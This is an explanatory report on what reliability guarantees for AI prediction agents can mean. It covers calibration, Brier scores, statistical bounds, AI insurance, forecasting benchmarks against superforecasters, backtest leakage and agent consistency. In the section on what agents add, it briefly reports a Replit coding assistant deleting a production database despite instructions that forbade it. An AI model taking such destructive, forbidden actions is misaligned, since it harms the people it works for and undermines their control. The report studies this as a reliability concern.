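# Reliability guarantees for AI agents that predict outcomes

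## What would it mean to guarantee an agent's prediction?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as search, code and databases. People now use such agents to predict outcomes, such as whether a loan will default or a patient will deteriorate, and the agents usually give their predictions as probabilities. A guarantee is a claim that the errors in these predictions stay below a stated level, for a stated population of cases, under stated assumptions. Statisticians, software engineers and insurers all offer what they call guarantees, but these differ considerably.

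A hypothetical lender has 100 loans, and ten of the borrowers will default. The base rate (the share of all cases in which the event happens) is therefore 10%. The lender wants an agent to predict which ten will default.

### What an agent adds to a predictive model

Lenders used statistical models for this job long before language models existed. Such a model takes a fixed list of inputs, such as income and payment history, and applies the same formula every time to produce a number. An agent plans, calls tools, retrieves documents and keeps a memory (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*). It may search for news of the borrower's employer on one application and not on the next, so the evidence behind each forecast depends on the agent's choices.

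An agent also takes many steps to reach a prediction. If it misreads an income figure early on, the later steps build on that error, and the final report may still look orderly. Lin and colleagues argue that a confidence score on the final answer comes too late to locate the error.

An agent that acts on its predictions can remove the evidence needed to check them. If it declines a loan application because it predicts default, nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid. Actions can also do harm that a wrong prediction alone could not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

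The lender therefore needs to predict both whether the borrower will default and whether the agent's answer is right. Rabanser and colleagues count the ability to recognise a likely failure as a separate dimension of reliability, which they call predictability. An estimate of risk doesn't show how far it can be trusted. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, borrow an example from weather forecasting: a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% on so little data that the figure deserves little trust. Similarly, an agent's report of a 40% risk of default doesn't show whether the agent read the right file or that of another borrower with the same name.

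### Two forecasters and 100 loans

Suppose two forecasters assess the lender's loans. Forecaster A gives every loan a 10% chance of default. Forecaster B gives 20 loans a 40% chance and the other 80 a 2.5% chance. Of the 20 loans, 8 default, and of the other 80, 2 default.

Both forecasters are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a set of events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A's 10% matches 10 defaults in 100, and B's two figures match 8 in 20 and 2 in 80. But A's forecast gives the lender no new information. A constant forecast at the base rate is always calibrated, as Lin and colleagues point out, but it does not distinguish between cases.

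A lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen (or higher confidence to the answers that are right) than to the rest. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that, in a random pair of one loan that defaulted and one that did not, the defaulted loan had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. There are 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. A ties on all of them and gets 0.5. B puts 624 pairs in the right order and 24 in the wrong order, and ties on 252, which gives 0.83.

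The Brier score registers both properties in one number. It takes its name from a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, and goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the result $y_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

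| | Sum over the 100 loans | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1² = 9.0 | 0.09 |
| Forecaster B | 8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.975² + 78 × 0.025² = 6.75 | 0.0675 |

The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating the cases, plus a term fixed by the base rate. For these loans the base-rate term is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Neither A nor B has a miscalibration penalty, and B gets a credit of 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.1)² = 0.0225, which is the whole difference between their scores. A forecaster who gave every loan 20% would score 0.10, worse than A by the miscalibration penalty of (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01.

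The same measures work for the prediction about the agent. Rabanser and colleagues use the agent's stated confidence as $p_i$ and whether the agent completed the task as $y_i$.

B is still a long way from naming the ten. Of the 20 borrowers it flags, 12 repay.

### Irreducible chance and missing knowledge

Whether anyone could beat B depends on why B stopped at 40%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili is at 50% on both, but they can look the word up in a dictionary and have no similar way to find out how the coin will land. Statisticians call uncertainty from irreducible chance aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. For the lender, uncertainty about whether a borrower has an undisclosed second loan is epistemic, and a search of a credit register might resolve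 it. Uncertainty about a factory closure that nobody has yet decided on is aleatoric today.

Chance limits how low an agent's error rate can go. Suppose that B's figures are the true probabilities and that no further information exists. The best yes-or-no prediction for every loan is then "will repay", which is wrong on average for 8 of the 20 flagged loans and 2 of the other 80. Even the best agent would therefore average 10 errors per 100 such loans, so nobody can honestly guarantee fewer.

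The floor depends on what information is available and how it is modelled, however, so "irreducible" means irreducible given that information and model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping groups of data points that separate completely once a second measurement is available.

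Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the division breaks down for agents. Its definitions already conflict in a simple case. A learner might have narrowed its hypotheses to two, one that an event is certain to happen and one that it is certain not to. One school says the learner is missing as much knowledge as possible, because the two hypotheses disagree completely, while another says it is missing close to the minimum, because only two hypotheses are left. Agents make the division harder to apply because they change their own information as they work. For example, the uncertainty in an ambiguous request looks irreducible until the agent asks the user what they meant.

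Lin and colleagues still keep the distinction because the two kinds call for different responses. In their view, an agent should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and search or hand the case over when a fact is missing. Keeping the distinction seems better for a guarantee, provided someone writes down what information the agent can reach before it must answer. Otherwise, a claim about the lowest possible error rate has no definite meaning.

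### The parts of a guarantee

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give a definition in which most of the parts are visible. The user chooses a loss, a number for how bad each kind of error is. The risk $R$ is the average loss over the population from which future cases come. The user then sets a risk target α, the highest average error rate (or average loss) that is acceptable, and a small probability δ. The guarantee is

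$$P(R \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The lender might fill it in like this:

| Part | The lender's version |
|---|---|
| Population | Personal loans to existing customers |
| Definition of error | The agent predicts repayment and the borrower defaults within two years |
| Risk target α | 5% of all loans |
| Confidence 1 − δ | 90% |
| Assumptions | Future applicants come from the same distribution as the past borrowers in the test |
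| Period of validity | One year, or until someone changes the agent |

The target α concerns errors on future loans, while the probability δ concerns the test from which the lender drew its conclusion. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee from such a procedure fails only when the past cases used to set it up were an unlucky draw, which happens with probability at most δ. If δ is 10% and 100 lenders each ran the procedure on their own records, one would expect up to ten to end up with a false guarantee, and those lenders could not tell from their own tests.

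The definition of error deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Bates and colleagues give the example of brain scans, where missing a stroke carries a loss of 100 and missing a normal scan a loss of 0.1. If the lender counts all errors equally, predicting "will repay" for every loan produces 10 errors, while refusing the 20 loans that B flags produces 14 (12 good borrowers refused and 2 defaults missed). The first policy makes fewer errors, and a vendor could advertise it as "90% accurate", but it catches no defaults. If a missed default costs five times as much as a lost customer, the first policy costs 50 and the second costs 22, so B's forecasts are worth using. The two policies cost the same when a missed default costs 1.5 times as much as a lost customer.

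The population matters just as much. On B's figures, a 5% target for errors of either kind cannot be met over all 100 loans, but it is easily met over the 80 low-risk ones, where answering "will repay" is wrong 2.5% of the time.

A guarantee for an agent's predictions needs an expiry date, which the formula does not include. When the supplier replaces the agent's underlying language model, the earlier test results no longer describe the system in use.

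### Proof, statistical bound, promise to pay

A formal proof shows by logic that a property holds in every situation that a mathematical model describes. The lender could prove, for instance, that its software never approves a loan whose instalments exceed a third of the borrower's recorded income. The proof involves no sampling and no δ. But it relies on recorded income, and the model doesn't cover whether the record is accurate or whether the borrower will keep their job.

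A statistical bound is based on past cases with known results. The definition from Bates and colleagues is of this kind, and so is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to build sets of answers that contain the truth at a chosen rate. These methods are attractive for agents because they treat the predictor as a black box. The bound holds even if the predictor is poor, although the sets of answers are then wide and unhelpful. These methods assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the past ones.

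A contractual promise to pay shifts the cost of an agent's errors to the guarantor without changing how often they occur. In March 2026 The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reported that the insurer Mosaic and the reinsurer Munich Re offer up to €15 million when an AI system misses an agreed accuracy target. Example targets include valuing a property within 10% of its sale price and detecting at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. If the fraud target is the only one, a detector could meet it by flagging every transaction. The insurers want past predictions compared with actual outcomes before they offer cover, so the contract also depends on statistical evidence.

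Real lenders can already buy something close to what the invented lender wanted. MKIII, a lending platform for US credit unions, sells a model that predicts defaults from over 4,000 variables per borrower. Munich Re's *Case Study* describes insurance for the losses that MKIII incurs from inaccurate predictions, and Armilla AI (2025), another insurance firm, announced a warranty that pays verified losses if the model's accuracy falls below set thresholds. Both documents are marketing, and neither gives the thresholds or the model's error rate. Munich Re's product page for the insurance, *aiSure*, says that it covers data drift and shifts in borrower behaviour, which are changes that void a statistical bound. Munich Re also acknowledges there that technical means cannot fully remove the risk of underperformance.

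Insurance for AI agents in general is newer and broader. Fortune (2025) described policies that pay when an agent causes harm, for example by leaking personal data or misquoting tax information. Auditors first try to make the agent fail, and the price depends on how well it withstands their tests. Such a policy covers harm from the agent's conduct and need not include any guarantee of forecast accuracy.

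### The average and the single case

The statistical bounds above guarantee accuracy only on average. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells each patient the range in which their blood pressure will fall after treatment. A 95% guarantee across all patients can hold even if the ranges are wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

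Barber and colleagues recall earlier proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 95% coverage in every individual case, rather than only overall, and still give useful ranges for a continuous quantity. The ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average. They then prove that a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, still requires ranges about as wide as those for 99.5% coverage overall.

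An older difficulty is what a probability for one person refers to. *On Individual Risk* (2014) discusses the risk that a particular man will die within 12 months. The natural method is to find people who resemble him in traits such as age, sex and smoking, and use their death rate. Adding a variable changes the group, and the risk with it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) describes the limit of this method, where the description is so detailed that it fits only one person and there is no group left in which to count deaths. Even if nature assigned that person a true probability, no amount of data could recover it.

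Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample, and applied every model to the same 100 patients. The models did about equally well on the group, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. For a single patient, the middle 95% of the estimates spanned 0.39 on average, even with 10,000 training cases, and for one patient it spanned 0.99. When only the random sample varied, the span was 0.04, and the usual confidence interval reflects only this source of variation. The tumours were malignant in 37% of cases. The researchers note that the spans would be narrower for a rarer event, so the lender should not assume that the 0.39 applies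 to its loans.

Barreñada and colleagues argue that using such a model is still justified if decisions based on it do more good than harm across the population. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) similarly argues that a 50% risk of attempted murder within the week would justify at least considering protective action, even though nobody could say whether the attempt would happen. The lender can reason this way because it holds all 100 loans, so its returns depend on the average. A borrower has only one application, and 12 of the 20 borrowers whom B flags would have repaid. For patients in the same position, Barreñada and colleagues recommend that doctors explain the uncertainty when discussing treatment, and that the estimate inform the decision without dictating it.

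## How accurately do AI agents predict events, and which events resist prediction?

The lender would want to see an agent's track record before trusting it with loans. Researchers have tested hundreds of AI systems on public events such as elections, interest-rate decisions and sports results, scoring them against what happened and against very good human forecasters. The best systems now do about as well as the people on those questions, though forecasters dispute what the comparison proves. Both people and machines are bad at predicting some other outcomes, including what happens to a single household.

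### How ForecastBench works

*How well can large language models predict the future*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks, ForecastBench publishes 500 yes-or-no questions about events that have not happened yet. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and public time series. One was whether the Philippines would see more riots over a 30-day window than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by a set date.

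ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *ForecastBench* (2024), reported that they beat the best language model of the time (p = 0.01). On the first leaderboard, shown in slides from ForecastBench (2025), the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the median forecast from members of the public.

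Newer models answer newer questions, and a raw Brier score depends heavily on which questions a forecaster got. Forecaster A scored 0.09 on the lender's loans without knowing anything about any borrower, because defaults are rare. A forecaster who knew equally little about events with a 50% base rate would score 0.25. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the price was 60% and the event happened, so the market's squared error is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% has a squared error of 0.09 and an adjusted score of −0.07. A forecaster who repeated the market price gets an adjusted score of zero.

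Dataset questions have no price, so the institute fits a statistical model in which the squared error of forecaster $i$ on question $j$ has a part that belongs to the forecaster, a part that belongs to the question, and noise:

$$(p_{ij} - y_j)^2 = a_i + q_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

This works as long as the forecasters' question sets overlap. The superforecasters share questions with the 2024 models, which share questions with later models, and so on up to the present. But the superforecasters share no questions with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they extrapolate the comparison through the models in between.

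Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The scale is easier to read, but an index of 70 is hard to interpret without knowing the questions. On the lender's loans, the ignorant Forecaster A would get 70 and Forecaster B would get 74.

### The claim of parity

In autumn 2025, the best model was still about 0.02 Brier points behind the superforecasters, and a linear extrapolation predicted parity in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity a few months sooner, in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system was Cassi AI's, and submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi AI's system was the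 first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above it, according to preliminary results.

"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the institute's test did not reject the null hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. For Cassi, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI (0.16 and 0.15) and Google DeepMind (0.14) were also too high to reject equal accuracy, though they were closer to the threshold for rejection.

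A test that finds no significant difference between two forecasters doesn't show that they are equally accurate, because a test on too few questions can miss even a large difference. For example, the lender's forecaster B is much better informed than A, yet a standard paired test on the 100 loans gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.053, so the two are "indistinguishable" by the usual 5% rule. To show parity, one would have to choose a margin too small to matter and show that the confidence interval for the real gap lies within it. The institute is more careful than many who repeat its claim. It says that parity is likely, that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

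### What the leading systems do

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the early 2026 version of Cassi's forecasting agent. The agent first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. It then retrieves current documents and filters them for relevance and date. Several language models each make a forecast, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

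For questions from prediction platforms, the system also compares its forecast with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a language model can revise the forecast. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, a large gain given that the gap between the system and the superforecasters was 0.017 at the time.

xAI's entry was much simpler. Its Grok model received the question and some standard tools (web search, search of the social network X, and a Python interpreter), made eight forecasts, and the team averaged them. It tied with Cassi at the time, so an elaborate pipeline is evidently not the only way to get there.

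In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen says the main advantage of AI forecasting agents is how much research they can do. He says an agent does in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. He also reports that agents sometimes misapply probability, are too confident in their reasoning, and can't open some web pages that people can.

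### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within weeks in *Not So Fast*. It objected first that the human side of the comparison stopped in July 2024 while the machines kept improving. The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and until it publishes the results, every claim of parity relies on the 2024 round.

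Good Judgment also says that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise. It cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams beat individuals. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post pointed out that the human benchmark is the median of a whole group, which is usually more accurate than any one member. Using the median gives the humans some of the benefit of a team, but not the benefit of discussion or later news.

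The company's complaint about the questions has some merit. The institute values market questions because they often require judgment about novel events, yet its examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records settle both. Superforecasters raised similar doubts before the July claim. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes participants in an institute survey who noted that many questions favour whoever has the most data, and that with new AI entries every two weeks, one would eventually pass the mark by luck.

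The last objection is that the systems may be copying the market prices that come with market questions. Bastani and colleagues themselves found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result, also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. According to its summary, the AI system matched the market while relying heavily on market trackers, and the superforecasters beat both.

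### Are the systems copying the market?

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous author, tested the claim on 423,396 forecasts. A forecaster who submits the market price gets an adjusted score of zero, so one who makes a real contribution must score better than zero. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After a correction for running 527 tests at once, none did significantly better.

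Ordinary models get most of their accuracy from the market price. According to Dominus, the institute's own baseline models score 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Without the correction for multiple tests, both beat it significantly (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus defends the uncorrected figures by arguing that other people had singled out these two beforehand. That defence works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less well for Cassi, which the institute singled out for ranking high on largely the same questions. Still, copying the market price can't by itself explain a score better than the market's. The superforecasters could see the price too, and one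 of them wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built a baseline that uses no language model. It answers market questions with the market price and dataset questions with the historical base rate. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, neither Cassi's system nor Grok beat this baseline significantly overall. Murphy's own agent did, but its clear gains were on dataset questions, and its lead over the market price on market questions could be due to chance. The Cassi and Grok entries dated from late 2025, so their results may not hold for the July 2026 versions.

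None of this work on copying has been peer reviewed. The GPT-4.5 finding comes from a blog post, Dominus's analysis from a forum, and Murphy's from a preprint. They agree well enough to support the limited conclusion that most systems add no information to the market price and a few may add a little. A lender has no such price to use, since nobody runs a prediction market on whether an individual customer will repay.

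### Bots against professionals

Contests on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoid several of Good Judgment's objections. Each season, ten professional forecasters with strong records on the platform answer new questions, see each other's forecasts and discuss them. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks a team of the ten best bots based on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't decide which bots make the team. For yes-or-no questions, it takes the median of the team's forecasts.

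The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a draw, and a negative average means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
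| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots assigned about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. For spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. The interval is more informative than a p-value because it limits how far ahead the professionals could plausibly have been. The latest result, published in December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), has a two-sided p-value of 0.935. In its July reply, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus for the claim that professionals led "by a large margin", but that is no longer true.

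Individual professionals did better against the bots than one would expect from the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. Pooling helps the bots only up to a point. The summer team of ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so adding weak forecasters made the pool worse.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Preseen collaborator quoted above says such tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests, which seems fair.

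### How a backtest leaks the answer

A serious drawback of live contests is the wait for outcomes. To learn how well an agent predicts two-year defaults, the lender has to wait two years. Checking whether forecasts are logically consistent requires no outcomes, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A backtest avoids the wait. The lender gives the agent loans from 2023, tells it to pretend that it is 2023, and compares its answers with the known results.

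If a language model's training data run past the forecast date, the model may reproduce the outcome from that data instead of predicting it, and instructing it to forget will not fix this. The safe course is to test the model only on events that resolved after its training ended.

Search is harder to control because it can expose an agent to information from after the event. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) lists several ways this can happen. Search engines filter by a page's stated date, but the page may have been updated since then. An article from before the event may appear beside newer headlines. The search engine writes its snippets at the time of the search, so they can include later information. The order of the results can also reveal the outcome, because pages that later events made prominent rank higher. For the lender, a search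 for a borrower's employer could return the bankruptcy notice that explains the default.

The wording of a question can also reveal its answer when the question is written from a news article that reports the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite one dataset in which over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer string before the dataset's makers edited them.

Their own benchmark, FABench, has 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. Agents search an archive of pages captured before that date, along with live web pages that a separate language model screens without seeing the question or the answer. The screener withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. The researchers rescreened 3,087 pages with more reasoning effort and found 14 that had passed but seemed to disclose later information. Murphy's audit of a similar four-layer defence found later information in 1.5% of the search results that got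 through. At that rate, if an agent reads 20 results per question and the leaks fall at random, about a quarter of the questions would involve at least one leak, though not every leak reveals the answer.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that leaks don't explain their results. The archive alone, which can't contain later pages, gave agents about four fifths of the improvement they got from the archive and the web together. Without any search, the best model scored only 55 on the Brier Index, so the models don't seem to have remembered the outcomes.

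### Where the agents of late 2026 fail

With search, the best agents on FABench scored 57 to 58. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with about 31% less squared error than a forecaster who always answers 50%. On the 54 questions that matched a contract on the prediction market Polymarket, six of the eight agents scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Because the environment blocked known prediction-market sites, this is some of the better evidence that agents can match the market without copying its price. However, 54 questions is a small sample, and the work is a preprint.

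On 76 questions, about a quarter of the set, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. On 28 of those, no model beat that baseline. Wang and colleagues traced some of the failures. In one, every published forecast of a film's opening weekend was too high, and the agents repeated the consensus they found. In others, an agent trusted a specific rumour over a newer official statement, or applied a correct fact about one coin's production schedule to a different coin. Search helped most when the decisive evidence was already public on the forecast date. Averaged over models, scores were highest on health questions (63.2) and no better than a coin flip on culture and weather.

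Some kinds of question have hardly been tested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that about a year earlier the institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as whether a borrower will default if the lender grants the loan. The same article says AI forecasting is unproven or weak on causal questions, long-range forecasts and the progress of AI itself. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. These benchmarks also don't cover predictions that change their own outcome, as when a bank's refusal pushes a struggling borrower into default.

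### Outcomes that resist everyone

The clearest evidence of a limit comes from an older project, the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. The challenge used data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families repeatedly from the child's birth to age nine, which gave 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. The organisers held back data from age 15 and asked teams to predict six outcomes: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

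The teams received the true outcomes for half the families, to train their models. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen, with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

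Of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions, the best reached an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four variables, three about the mother and one about the outcome or something similar at age nine, did almost as well. The choice of method mattered little, and the teams mostly predicted the same families badly.

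By the same measure, Forecaster B in the lender example has an R² of 1 − 0.0675/0.09 = 0.25, slightly higher than the best entries in the challenge. Layoffs, a common reason for missed loan payments, were among the outcomes that the teams could hardly predict at all.

For *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in depth. They divide prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises because an algorithm can't find the best possible rule from limited data, and data on more families would reduce it. Irreducible error is what the best rule would still get wrong with the available variables. Better measurement could reduce some of it, but not the part that comes from events after the last interview. They conclude that we should expect many tasks of this kind to be unpredictable, even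 with complex algorithms and large datasets.

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on Danish register entries about the jobs, income and health of about six million people, treating the entries like words in a sentence. It predicted early death better than the older methods they compared it with, which suggests that richer records can help. But early death is a different target from eviction or a lost job, and the gain came from detailed registers that most lenders don't have. An agent can't make up for missing registers by searching the web, because little of what determines a household's next two years is public.

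## Are agents consistent, and do they know when they are likely to fail?

If the lender gives an agent the same loan file twice, it may get two different answers. An average score on a forecasting benchmark doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the agent is more likely to be wrong when it expresses doubt. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured both in a 2026 study. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tasks with known answers.

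### How the study worked

The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one correct answer, that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database.

Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. The errors distort calibration scores as well as accuracy. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an accuracy of 53% on all 50 tasks and 72% on the 26 clean ones, and its calibration score rises from 0.56 to 0.77. An agent looks overconfident when it solves a task but is marked wrong because of a faulty answer key. A lender whose records list repaid loans as defaults would misjudge its agent in the same way.

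The protocol called for five runs of every task. The researchers set the temperature to zero where possible, since temperature controls deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. Some variation remains even then, because rounding errors depend on how busy the server is. The researchers also ran the tasks with instructions that GPT-4o had reworded, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with changed data formats. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was.

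The results fall into four dimensions: consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it copes with changed conditions), predictability (whether its confidence matches its success) and safety (how bad its rule violations are). The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare catastrophes. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

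### Measuring consistency

An agent's outcome consistency is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of the agent's runs on a task that succeed.

A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. A task that it solves 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that it solves 60% of the time scores 0.04.

For yes-or-no predictions, the lender can compute this consistency score before any loan falls due, without knowing whether the predictions are right. If the agent predicts default in four of five runs, it is right in 80% of runs if the borrower defaults and 20% if not, and both give a score of (0.6)² = 0.36.

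The score overstates an agent's consistency when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but in five runs it will sometimes succeed or fail every time by luck, and its expected score is 0.2. With three runs, the expected score is 0.33.

An earlier version of the formula had the opposite fault. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the formula gave every task with mixed results a negative value, which the software then raised to zero. An agent that solved a task four times out of five therefore got no more credit than one that solved it three times. The mistake, which readers spotted, made the preprint's figures for outcome consistency too low.

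Consistency also covers how the agent works. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and another compares the order of the actions. Agents scored better on the first because they tended to choose similar actions but take them in a different order. Their use of time and computing also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Outcomes, actions and resources each make up a third of the consistency score, which is itself a third of the overall reliability score, so outcome consistency counts for only a ninth of the total. A lender that has to explain its refusals would care about the actions too, since two runs that reach the same decision may rely on different evidence.

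### Success once and success every time

Two other measures keep success and failure apart. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance of success in all k. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

| Agent | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks | 60% | 60% |
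| Solves every task 60% of the time | 99% | 8% |
| Solves every task 90% of the time | over 99.9% | 59% |

The first two agents have the same accuracy. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can recognise a good result among several bad ones, such as writing a program that either runs or crashes. A lender can't pick out the correct forecast among five until the loan falls due, so pass^k is more relevant for forecasts like these.

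The published results show how much pass@k, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k runs, can exceed pass^k, the share it solves every time. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. These figures fit three runs per task, not the five in the protocol, with 62 successes in 78 runs and mixed results on five of the 26 tasks. GPT-5.5 therefore solved 23 or 24 tasks at least once but only 18 or 19 every time, so its pass@3 was about 90% and its pass^3 about 71%.

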